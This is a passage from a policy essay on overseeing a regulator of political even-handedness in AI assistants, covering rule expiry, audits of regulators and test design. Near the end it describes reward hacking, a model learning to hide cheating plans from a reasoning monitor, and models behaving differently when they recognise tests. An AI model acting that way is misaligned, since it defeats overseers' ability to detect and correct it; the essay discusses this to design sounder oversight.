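Staggering expiry dates limits the damage from any one failure to reauthorize. Texas spreads the expiry dates of 134 bodies over six legislative sessions, so a single deadlock cannot close them all. The norms body's rules could also expire in different years, although each expiry date would give lobbyists another opportunity to influence them.

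It seems best here to make the norms body permanent but have its rules expire unless renewed. The even-handedness rule would expire after, say, three years unless the body's members readopted it after a new consultation and with a new statement of reasons. They would have to address what researchers had learned since the first vote and answer any earlier dissent. Renewal would not need the legislature's approval, so no legislator could demand a favour in exchange for it. The obvious risk is that the members would renew their own work out of habit. Courts could set aside a renewal that ignored important new evidence, and the legislature could still repeal the rule by an open vote. A separate review of the body's statute every ten years, outside election years, would let legislators reconsider its remit, and the statute would stay in force by default.

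### What happens to the models

If the even-handedness rule lapses, perhaps because a budget dispute held up its renewal, the norms body immediately loses the power to fine anyone for breaking it. But AI assistants go on answering the question about the voting age much as they did the day before, as they would after a court cancelled the rule.

Once the rule lapses, how assistants behave depends on each developer. One that wants its assistant to favour votes at sixteen can rewrite the system prompt. Another may change nothing for years, and its later models may behave the same way because developers reuse specifications and grading instructions and often train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the downloaded copies. Users could not tell which assistants still followed the rule.

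Older kinds of law can also have effects that outlast them. Ginsburg et al. argue that a short-lived law can move people out of an established pattern, and they discuss a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, as an example. Bar owners and customers know when a ban has ended and can decide whether to go back to smoking indoors, but a trained model keeps the tendency it learned without anyone deciding that it should.

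This delay is useful if the rule lapsed by accident, since the legislature has some time to renew it before most answers change, but it does harm if the legislature ended the rule because it was wrong. For example, if the norms body had listed as contested whether an election was counted properly, and the courts later settled the matter, assistants trained to present both sides could go on doing so long after the rule had ended.

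The Digital Omnibus specifies how new rules apply to systems already on the market. Most high-risk systems on the market when the new duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Generative systems on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial. A sunset clause for AI behaviour needs equally specific terms for when a rule expires.

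The statute should require each developer to publish, before the even-handedness rule expires, which of its models it trained to follow the rule and whether it intends to keep them that way. For a year after expiry, developers should have to announce any change to how their assistants handle contested questions, and the norms body should keep testing the assistants and publishing the results. Investigations that began before expiry should continue to a decision, because otherwise developers under investigation would benefit from stalling. If the legislature ended the rule because the rule was mistaken, it could require developers to correct the trained behaviour in their next model and to use the system prompt to correct it until then. If the norms body is also expiring, the statute must name another body to do this work and keep the records.

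## External audits of the regulator

Legislators who review a regulator at an annual hearing or before a renewal vote depend heavily on what the regulator chooses to tell them. External auditors can check that account against the regulator's files. They don't need a complaint or a lawsuit to start work, so they can examine decisions that nobody has challenged.

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that these audits of companies cover only unequal outcomes by race and gender. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department itself, examining whether the city was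 enforcing the law. Audits of companies and audits of their regulator can give opposite results, since companies may comply even when the regulator does little, or break the law despite diligent enforcement.

### What auditors can examine

A financial audit checks whether a body's accounts are correct. Auditors of the norms body would trace fines and industry fees to bank records. A compliance audit checks whether the body followed the law and its own procedures, for instance whether it consulted on changes to its list of contested questions.

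In a performance audit, called a value-for-money study in Britain, auditors assess whether the regulator achieves its purposes economically and effectively. A regulator could keep perfect accounts and follow every procedure yet fail to stop AI assistants from volunteering political opinions. Of the types of audit, a performance audit is the most likely to reveal such a failure.

In a peer review, people from similar bodies examine the regulator. They know the work, so they can tell a real difficulty from an excuse. In 2022, Ofcom and regulators from Australia, Fiji and Ireland launched a network to share experience of online safety, and a regulator that sets norms for AI could look for reviewers in a similar group. But peers may be lenient with a colleague who will review them next, and they often share the same profession and assumptions.

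### A performance audit from start to finish

Britain's National Audit Office examined Ofcom while Parliament was still debating the Online Safety Bill, and published its findings in *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023).

The head of the NAO decides what to audit, although he must consider proposals from the Commons Public Accounts Committee. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has less freedom in practice. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, 96% of the resources it spent on audits went to subjects that Congress had requested or required. The British arrangement would suit a norms body better, because legislators could otherwise order an audit of any ruling about their own party.

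Auditors need criteria, or they would only be giving opinions. The NAO took its criteria from its own 2021 guidance on good regulation. These criteria included whether the planned rules were clear, whether Ofcom was trying to act proportionately and in time, and whether anyone would measure the effects.

British law gives the National Audit Office access to the documents it reasonably needs. For its audit of Ofcom, its team read published and unpublished papers, including the minutes of the board that ran Ofcom's preparations, and compared spending and recruitment with the original plans. It also held more than 25 interviews, nine of them with Ofcom officials. In most of the sessions with Ofcom and its sponsoring ministry, officials gave presentations on topics the auditors had set and then took questions. This format is efficient, but it lets the audited body frame the subject, so the team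 checked what it heard against other sources. The team interviewed companies such as Google, Meta and Roblox, but its list of interviewees includes no group that speaks for users. An audit of the norms body should interview such groups as well.

The NAO found that Ofcom had made a good start. By March 2023 Ofcom had 346 staff working on online safety, close to its 2020 plan, but it had just raised its estimate of the staff it needed to more than 450 and had not secured the money. It expected to regulate over 100,000 services, most of them abroad, and to supervise only about 20 of them closely. The most serious finding for later accountability was that the ministry lacked solid data on how much harm people suffered before the law took effect, which makes it hard to say with much confidence whether the law has reduced harm.

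The audited body then responds, and someone has to follow up. One of the NAO's recommendations was that Ofcom make sure the data it collects are good enough to show when its approach is failing. Two weeks after the audit appeared, the Public Accounts Committee opened an inquiry, *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023). The committee reported in February 2024, and the government replied that May. The NAO also keeps a public tracker of its recommendations.

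Ofcom has since hired the people it said it needed. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that it had 450 new staff and was shifting from writing codes to changing what companies do (*The work of Ofcom* (2026)). That month Ofcom also published its first *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). The amount of harm children suffer, however, had not "significantly" changed, William (2026) reported in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK, Ofcom says*. Two weeks later, the chair of a Lords committee cited the same finding and noted that it covered only the first nine months of the children's safety duties (Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026)).

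Nine months is a short time, and a regulator can prepare well for a law that turns out to do little, so the result doesn't show that the NAO was wrong in 2023. It does mean that an audit of preparations should be followed a few years later by an audit of results. At the start of December 2026, none of the ten newest reports on the NAO website was about online safety.

### Keeping the auditor independent

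An auditor who depends on the regulator, or on the ministry responsible for it, has a reason to soften criticism. The usual protections are a long fixed term for the head auditor, a budget that ministers do not control, freedom to choose what to audit, access to records and the right to publish findings.

GAO's head serves a single 15-year term. A congressional commission recommends at least three candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. GAO's independence is most vulnerable between terms, because an acting head who wants the permanent job needs the president's nomination. When Gene Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, the office's chief operating officer took over as acting head.

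Australia's specialised auditor for two financial regulators shows how an auditor can be independent in law but not very independent in practice. The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA), which followed a royal commission into misconduct by banks and other financial firms, assesses ASIC, which polices companies and markets, and APRA, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. FRAA's *Effectiveness and Capability Review of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2022) examined how ASIC sets priorities, monitors firms and grants licences. It made four recommendations, on data and technology, dealings with outsiders, the range of staff skills, and ASIC's ability to measure its own effectiveness, and found ASIC "generally effective and capable" (Bright Law's *Effectiveness and capability review of ASIC*), though ASIC's press release left out the word "generally".

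The government put little pressure on ASIC to act. In a statement published by the Australian Treasury (2022), it encouraged ASIC to consider the recommendations. The next year, APRA received five recommendations, including one to work harder at understanding the risks in pension funds, and promised to act on the findings (Professional Planner).

The FRAA reports to a minister, and its secretariat sits inside the Treasury. The Australian Treasury's *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority* (2025) contains a June 2023 briefing in which the minister received the preliminary recommendations on APRA and a request to agree to a plan to table the final report on 13 July. The government welcomed the report that day (Australian Treasury's *Effectiveness and capability review of APRA* (2023)). Early access does not mean that the minister changed anything, but an auditor should not need a minister's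 agreement on when to publish.

The reviews have also become rarer. The founding Act required an assessment of both regulators every two years (Australian Government, 2023). According to the FRAA website, the next reports are now due by 30 June 2028 and then every five years, and work cannot start until a new panel is appointed. Nearly five years could therefore pass between reviews. The Office for Regulatory Performance that a Lords committee proposed for Britain would avoid most of these problems because it would not depend on a ministry.

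### One violation or seventeen

The New York audit is the most useful precedent for a norms body because the auditors redid some of the regulator's work. DCWP is a city department, not an independent regulator, but the method would work for either. Voters elect the state comptroller separately, so the comptroller does not depend on the city's mayor.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). These cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

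If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6% of them. The true figure could be quite different, because potential violations are not proven and a single company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published bias audits. The sample therefore leaves out employers that ignored the law and published nothing, which may be the worst cases. Still, two teams looking at the same documents should not differ by a factor of 17, and the comparison would be damaging even if half of the auditors' findings were mistaken.

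The auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department had received very few complaints between July 2023 and June 2025 and had not investigated why. "Fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from the public to alert legislators to problems, failed here because complaints did not reliably reach even the department. If a body that sets norms for AI behaviour cites a low number of complaints about slanted answers as a success, it should expect auditors to test its complaints system in the same way.

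DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It resisted proposals to research the lack of complaints, look for violations without waiting for complaints, and fully investigate the 17 possible violations the auditors had found. As a result, nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations.

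The department now has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement (WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026)). These changes may not be due to the audit, because the city also has a new mayor, who might have made them anyway. Other audits of the city have had slower results. In August 2026 the same comptroller found that New York had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations on how its government should use AI (McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

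### Why a high implementation rate can mislead

Audit offices often report the share of their recommendations that agencies carry out. GAO's rate was 70% in the financial year that ended in September 2024 and 77% the following year, against a target of 80% for the second year. The two rates are not comparable because GAO began giving agencies five years to act instead of four, which may account for much of the apparent improvement. GAO said it made the change because problems had become more complex and took longer to fix, which is plausible.

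The rate also depends on which recommendations count and what "implemented" means. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that Congress and agencies had fully addressed 72% (1,538 of 2,148) of the recommendations from GAO's work since 2011 on overlapping federal programmes. Including partly addressed recommendations raises the figure to 77%.

Even a well-defined implementation rate doesn't measure benefit, since it gives a new filing system the same weight as a reform that protects millions of people. Auditors can also raise the rate by recommending what an agency already plans to do. New York City accepted ten of 13 proposals, also 77%, but those it resisted were probably the most likely to uncover violations.

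GAO counts benefits separately. It reported $62.7 billion in financial benefits for 2025, about $68 for each dollar it cost, and its staff must document a causal link to its work before claiming any benefit. The NAO, which counts both the money its work saves and other benefits to citizens, reported £572 million for 2022. These are better measures than a percentage, although each office decides which benefits to claim. Neither would help much with a norms body, because improvements such as a fairer AI answer about the voting age don't save public money. Auditors would do better to repeat their original test. If a second team finds 17 problems where the regulator found one, and three years later finds five where the regulator found four, the regulator has improved, regardless of any administrative changes it made.

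### An audit plan for the norms body

| Area | What auditors would do | What should worry them |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evidence | Trace each factual claim behind the rule to its source, and look for test results that the body left out | Claims that rest on data only developers could supply |
| Consistency of enforcement | Have a second team decide a random sample of closed cases again, without seeing the first decision | Different results that mostly favour one political side or one developer |
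| Conflicts of interest | Compare staff members' past and later jobs and their investments with the cases they handled | Anyone who worked on a former or future employer's case |
| Contacts with developers | Compare the body's log of meetings with calendars, emails and the developers' own records | Missing meetings, or wording that moved from a private submission into the rule |

Ofcom's experience suggests that the norms body's evidence will be weak. Ofcom expected to get much of the data for judging its own success from the companies it regulates, and its earlier work with video platforms had already shown the limits of such data. The norms body's auditors should find out how much of its evidence someone outside the industry has checked. They would leave testing the assistants to specialists, but should confirm that the body published all its test results, including awkward ones.

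To check whether the regulator treats political complaints consistently, auditors might begin by counting how many it acted on from each side. Suppose it received 100 complaints that an assistant leaned left and 100 that one leaned right, and acted on 40 of the first group and 30 of the second. A regulator that treated both sides alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the gap is weak evidence of bias. If it had acted on 40 and 20, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about one in 500. But one group of complaints may have been better founded, so a second team has to decide the cases again. Removing the names of developers and parties from the files would help, but it cannot hide which way an answer about abortion leans, so the team should include people with different politics.

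Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when a few companies employ most of the field's experts. Ofcom recruited from Google and Meta, as well as from child protection charities, the police and other regulators. Banning such hires would leave the norms body unable to understand the models it regulates. Auditors should instead check that new recruits did not work on their old employers' cases for a fixed period, and look at where senior staff went when they left.

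The regulator also needs to meet developers. By March 2023 Ofcom had met more than 70 online services, and by April it had held 104 meetings and other sessions with civil society bodies. Auditors cannot tell from these numbers, however balanced they look, who influenced a draft. They could pick ten changes between the draft and final versions of the even-handedness rule and trace each to its source. If six came from one developer's private submission and the published reasons mention none of them, Parliament and the public should know. The same check would cover legislators' private calls if the statute required a log of them.

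The auditors would need access to everything the norms body holds, including training records that developers supplied in confidence, and would need to be legally bound to protect trade secrets. A first audit in the body's second year could examine its preparations and record a baseline. The auditors should audit enforcement two years later and publish the results well away from an election.

### Auditing a rule about values

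Many audit laws do not let auditors question the merits of a regulator's policy objectives, which is what its critics most want examined. The National Audit Act 1983, under which the UK's National Audit Office examined Ofcom, does not entitle the head of that office to question the merits of a body's objectives. Under international standards for performance audit, auditors likewise should not question the legislature's intentions. The US Government Accountability Office has a wider role, which includes analysing for Congress the implications of proposed policies.

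The main argument for barring the National Audit Office (NAO) from questioning policy goals is democratic, since voters elect legislators to set those goals and the NAO is unelected. The limit also protects the NAO, because an office that told ministers their goals were wrong would soon look partisan, and the next government would have an excuse to ignore it.

This reasoning applies only partly to a norms body. The legislature chose the rule's general aim, but the body's own unelected members decided when a disagreement counts as open, so the democratic argument for deferring to them on that choice is weaker. But letting auditors overrule it would just move the choice to another unelected office.

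A workable limit on audits would be to take the statute's aims as fixed but let auditors test everything the regulator built on them. Auditors could check the regulator's factual claims, such as its count of assistants that volunteered a political view. They could also test whether it applies its own criteria evenly by comparing its list of contested questions with opinion polls, without taking a position on those questions.

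The method fails where the regulator has set no threshold for how much of the public must be on each side, because auditors would have to choose one themselves. They can avoid this by reporting results for several thresholds. For example, they might find that the list omits nine questions at a 10% threshold and wrongly includes six at 30%. They can also report that the rule is too vague to audit, which is a serious finding because developers have to follow the same rule.

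Auditors will still have to make some judgements. They choose which decisions to sample, and a team that examines immigration but never taxation favours some people's concerns over others'. They also decide what counts as effective. If a rule halves the number of opinions an AI system volunteers but doubles the number of times it refuses to discuss politics, no audit method can determine whether that is a success. The auditors can report both numbers and ask the norms body which effect it considers more important and why. If its members have never discussed the question, the auditors should report that too.

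## Measuring what a rule does to AI systems

External auditors can confirm that a norms body tests AI assistants and publishes all the results, but specialists have to design the tests. Every other forum that holds the body to account also depends on the specialists' tests. A committee questioning the chair, a court reviewing the even-handedness rule and legislators reconsidering the body's remit all need to know whether the rule changes how assistants answer political questions.

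### Turning the rule into criteria

Graders could test the even-handedness rule by checking whether each answer includes every position the norms body lists as "main", describes each in terms its supporters would accept, and leaves out any verdict the user did not ask for. They should also count refusals as failures, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by never discussing politics.

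The norms body should count failures as well as average the slant of all answers. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) scored answers about Swedish policy proposals from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely in favour). They pointed out that a model's average can be close to zero either because most answers are balanced or because one-sided answers cancel out. In the second case, users still get one-sided answers, and it doesn't help them that others get the opposite ones.

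OpenAI and Anthropic each had to choose criteria for the even-handedness tests they published in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors and did worst on emotionally charged prompts. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, but this is a poor measure of how often political answers are slanted, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

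Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposite political sides, such as essays defending each party's health policy. The grader checked whether the model helped equally well with both, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether it refused either request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, which is a conflict of interest, although two rivals outscored both Claude models.

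The companies have since released newer models, but the norms body could still use both designs. Paired prompts alone would miss an assistant that helps both sides write equally good essays but tells everyone who asks about the voting age that it should be sixteen.

### Why independent tests disagree

Independent tests in 2026 produced very different results for the same companies' models. In June, the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind several chatbots. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reported that ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time. The Post's own article, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), reported that OpenAI's model gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

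OpenAI's model looked much more neutral in the Swedish study. Bruinsma and colleagues combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings, and collected 148,302 responses from six models. With neutral framing, GPT's answers were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini and nine for Grok. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's answers gave only arguments in favour.

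The two studies used different languages, tasks and model versions, so both may be right. One request that the Swedish study classed as neutral was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that argued only for the euro in response would not break the even-handedness rule, which forbids only views that the user did not request.

In a third test, before the American midterm elections, a research studio told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races without hedging. OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model, and that the results did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

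For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 users in five states send election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts a few days before the vote. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. Forcing an assistant to choose can reveal a leaning that rarely appears as open advice, but it does not show that the assistant breaks the even-handedness rule.

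Bruinsma and colleagues noted that neutrality has competing and sometimes incompatible meanings, and that removing all political judgement is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable. An assistant could give each side equal space, treat mirrored requests alike, or give each claim the weight its evidence deserves. Weighing claims by their evidence will make the assistant sound closer to some parties than to others on climate change.

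Measuring how close a model is to each party is not enough to show whether it is politically biased. All six models in the Swedish study were closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, but no difference in a model's distance from two parties remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even a significant difference would not prove bias, because neutrality does not require a model to agree equally with every party. The norms body would have to state which meaning of neutrality it uses for which questions before testing. It might require equal treatment on the voting age, where the dispute is mainly about values, and accuracy on vaccine safety.

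### Asking what users ask, where they ask it

The wording of a prompt can create the slant that a test then measures. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts made by inserting a topic into a fixed template with prompts that an AI model had written in the style of real users. On neutral requests for information about climate change, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini leaned toward urgency by 1.63 points with the templates, on a scale with a maximum of 2, but by only 0.39 with the more natural prompts. The template's phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" seems to have presupposed that the problem was serious.

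Politically loaded words have a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that contested terminology shifted the stance of all ten models in the study. The norms body should therefore ask about the voting age in plain words and in each side's words, such as "letting children vote" and "young citizens shut out of democracy".

Testing a model through its API can also give misleading results about its chat product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the APIs and chat products of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine benchmarks of ability, social bias and other behaviour, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts did not reliably close the gap. A constant gap would cancel out when the norms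 body compared scores before and after its rule, but a developer might update only its chat product, and API tests would then miss the change.

Chat products may also remember their users. The Princeton participants asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by a small amount on average, about 0.1 standard deviations. The analysis is preliminary, but some answers changed much more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan got an answer that graders rated as neutral with memory off, but one that recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The norms body would miss such answers if it tested only new accounts.

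### Grading the answers

Having people read tens of thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers mostly use AI graders. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three AI graders had a correlation of 0.626 with human ratings of 100 answers. Those answers came from the condition in which the AI graders agreed least, so this was a hard test. Graders of that quality can detect a trend across thousands of answers, but a regulator should not fine a developer based only on their scores for a single answer.

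Graders that agree may share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three models from different companies to rate answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The graders agreed closely, but they gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of +15.5. If the norms body rewarded scores near zero, developers would have to make their assistants lean slightly to the right.

Adding more AI graders may not remove the bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI graders' ratings of a model tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same answers did not. Using several graders did not correct this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when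 they came from different companies.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in political conflicts, used several safeguards that the norms body could copy. The researchers swapped the countries in otherwise identical scenarios and chose a grader from a company whose models they were not testing. They then rescored every pair of answers with a second company's model, and two people assessed 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores. The norms body should also include control answers whose slant is already known in every round. People with different politics should grade a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one or when.

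### Did the rule cause the change?

Suppose the even-handedness rule covers the largest assistants and exempts smaller ones. The norms body tests both groups before the rule and again a year later, using 1,000 separate prompts for each group in each period. The table shows the share of answers that pass.

| Models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 70% | 82% | +12 points |
| Uncovered | 68% | 75% | +7 points |

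Developers would probably have improved the covered models somewhat without the rule. The 7-point change in the uncovered models is an estimate of that improvement, so the rule's estimated effect is 12 − 7 = 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The estimate is uncertain because another set of prompts would have given slightly different pass rates. For a pass rate p from n prompts, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n. Adding the variances of the four rates gives (0.210 + 0.148 + 0.218 + 0.188)/1,000. The standard error is the square root of this sum, about 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.4 to 10.4 points.

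This interval includes zero, so a developer could fairly tell a committee that the test had not shown any effect, but not that it had shown the rule to be useless, because an effect of ten points fits the data as well as no effect does. With 4,000 prompts per group and period and the same percentages, the standard error would halve and the interval would exclude zero, running from about 2.3 to 7.7 points.

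The norms body should choose the number of prompts in advance. If the true effect were five points, a test with 1,000 prompts would produce an interval entirely above zero only about 44% of the time, compared with about 95% for a test with 4,000 prompts.

These calculations assume that answers are independent, but an assistant that mishandles a question about abortion will often mishandle the same question when it is reworded. If testers use m wordings of each question, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between results for the same question. The table below uses the same pass rates and sets ρ to 0.1.

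| Prompts per group and period | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 separate questions | −0.4 to 10.4 |
| 4,000 separate questions | 2.3 to 7.7 |
| 200 questions in 20 wordings each (4,000 prompts) | 0.4 to 9.6 |
| 50 questions in 80 wordings each (4,000 prompts) | −3.1 to 13.1 |

The design with 50 questions uses four times as many prompts as the first design but gives a less precise answer. Models from one company also resemble each other. If the rule covers only four developers and one of them happens to release a much better model that year, more prompts cannot separate the effect of that release from the effect of the rule. The norms body should publish each developer's change as well as the average.

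The method also assumes parallel trends: without the rule, the covered models would have improved by the same seven points as the uncovered ones. This could easily be false, for example because the American government's neutrality requirements for the models it buys put pressure mainly on developers large enough to sell to it. The norms body can check the assumption by testing both groups several times before the rule. If the covered models had already been gaining two points more than the others in each period, a better estimate of the effect would be three points.

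The norms body should run its first test before it publishes the draft rule. Developers will read the draft and may retrain their models to comply during the consultation, which would raise the "before" score and hide part of the rule's effect.

### How the result can mislead

The rule may change models it does not cover. A small developer might copy a large one's published specification, train its model on a covered model's answers, or prepare for the rule to apply to it later. If the rule caused three of the uncovered models' seven points in these ways, its effect on covered models would be eight points, not five. A comparison with assistants in a country without such a rule could help, although developers often sell the same model everywhere.

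Developers who train their models to do well on the test create the opposite error. Without the rule, the covered models in the example would have passed 77% of the time. If developers found phrasing that got the grader to pass about one in five of the remaining 23%, the measured effect would be five points even though the answers were as slanted as before. The norms body can publish marked examples but keep the test prompts secret and replace them every round. Models that pass 90% of published examples but only 75% of new questions have probably learned the examples better than the rule.

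A penalty can also teach a model to hide a behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the text the first produced while working toward an answer and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised flagged reasoning heavily, the model learned to leave plans to cheat out of this text and kept cheating. Counting only the cheating it openly planned would have greatly overestimated the improvement. The researchers recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

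The OpenAI experiment concerned programming rather than politics, but the even-handedness rule could have a similar effect. Explicit opinions are the easiest failure to detect, so developers will probably remove them first. An assistant could stop volunteering that the voting age should be sixteen but still put the best arguments for the change first and describe the objections as fears. The Princeton researchers traced the slant they found to what answers emphasised, and saw no substantial differences in tone or sources. The norms body should therefore report explicit opinions separately from one-sided coverage. If explicit opinions fall by half and one-sided coverage does not change, the rule has mostly made the slant harder to notice.

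Models may also answer differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic audited its Claude Mythos 5.2 model using tools that read a model's internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had not reported how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

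Those evaluations tested for dangerous conduct, often in elaborate scenarios, while a short question about the voting age looks much more like ordinary use. But political tests can be recognisable too. Chalkidis found that AI models distinguished template prompts from real ones more sharply than people did, although he did not test whether this changed the models' answers.

The norms body could measure the effect directly by sending the same questions in two forms, one that looks like ordinary use and one that announces a neutrality test. If covered models passed 88% of the announced questions and 80% of the ordinary ones, the lower figure would be the better guide to what users get. The check would still miss a model that recognised both forms as tests, so the norms body also needs evidence from real conversations. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal some suspicion of a test, but the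 British government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Access the statute would have to guarantee

The norms body cannot run these tests properly if developers decide what it may see. Its statute should first guarantee access to the product the public uses, with the same system prompt, filters and memory. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer health questions, urges regulators to require APIs that let researchers reproduce consumer products at scale. The norms body needs such APIs too, but a developer could make them behave better than the public product, so it also needs ordinary accounts that developers cannot identify. The law should protect testers who use these accounts from claims that they broke a company's terms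 of service.

Rate limits can also slow testing. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours, partly to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, the 8,000 prompts needed for one period of the larger test would take almost a week of continuous work. A developer could change its product in that time, so the statute should entitle the norms body to higher limits.

Outsiders usually can't tell exactly which model they have tested. Wang and colleagues had to match each chat product to the closest API version because companies do not generally reveal which version produced an answer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that many updates are unannounced, so a model can change while keeping the same name. Developers should have to keep a dated record of every change to the model, system prompt, filters and memory that could affect political answers. They should also preserve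 working copies of each major version, including the one in use before the draft rule appeared. The norms body could then put new questions to the old and current versions and have the same graders mark both sets of answers.

These duties must also apply to some developers whose models the rule doesn't cover, or there will be no comparison group. A small company may reasonably resent having to help test a rule it doesn't have to follow, so its duties should be light. Allowing test accounts and reporting major changes would probably be enough.

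Inspectors should also be able to read a covered developer's specification, the instructions it gave graders during training, and any training data that resembles the test questions. This material would help show whether the developer had taught its model the rule or only the test. Inspectors should see the model's reasoning in its original form, but the norms body should not fine developers for what that reasoning contains. Such fines would encourage developers to penalise suspicious reasoning during training, and the OpenAI experiment suggests that models would then learn to hide it.

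Real conversations are the best check on test awareness, but they are also the most private records a developer holds. The norms body could study them without taking copies by having the developer run an approved grader on a random sample inside the developer's own systems and hand over only the counts, while an independent inspector checks the sampling and the code. Another method is to have volunteers share answers, as in the Algorithms+Elections Project, where participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide anything personal. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the norms body should use both methods and investigate if the results differ.

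## How the mechanisms work together and where they leave gaps

Every forum that oversees the norms body can use reliable tests of AI assistants and a clear statement of the body's reasons. Once the body has published its grounds for calling the voting age a contested issue, judges can decide whether those grounds are lawful, auditors can trace each factual claim to its source, and a committee can ask why the body rejected the alternatives. Whoever later decides whether to renew the rule can read the test results before voting.

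### What the forums supply to one another

Courts depend on published reasons more than any other forum does. Under *Chenery*, American judges can do little except send a decision back if the regulator did not record its reasons.

Auditors can spend months examining a regulator's files, but they cannot make it act on what they find. A committee can use their findings to ask the regulator's chair in public why nothing has changed, though it has perhaps two hours to do so. Britain's Public Accounts Committee, for example, could begin with the auditors' findings when it examined Ofcom's online safety work.

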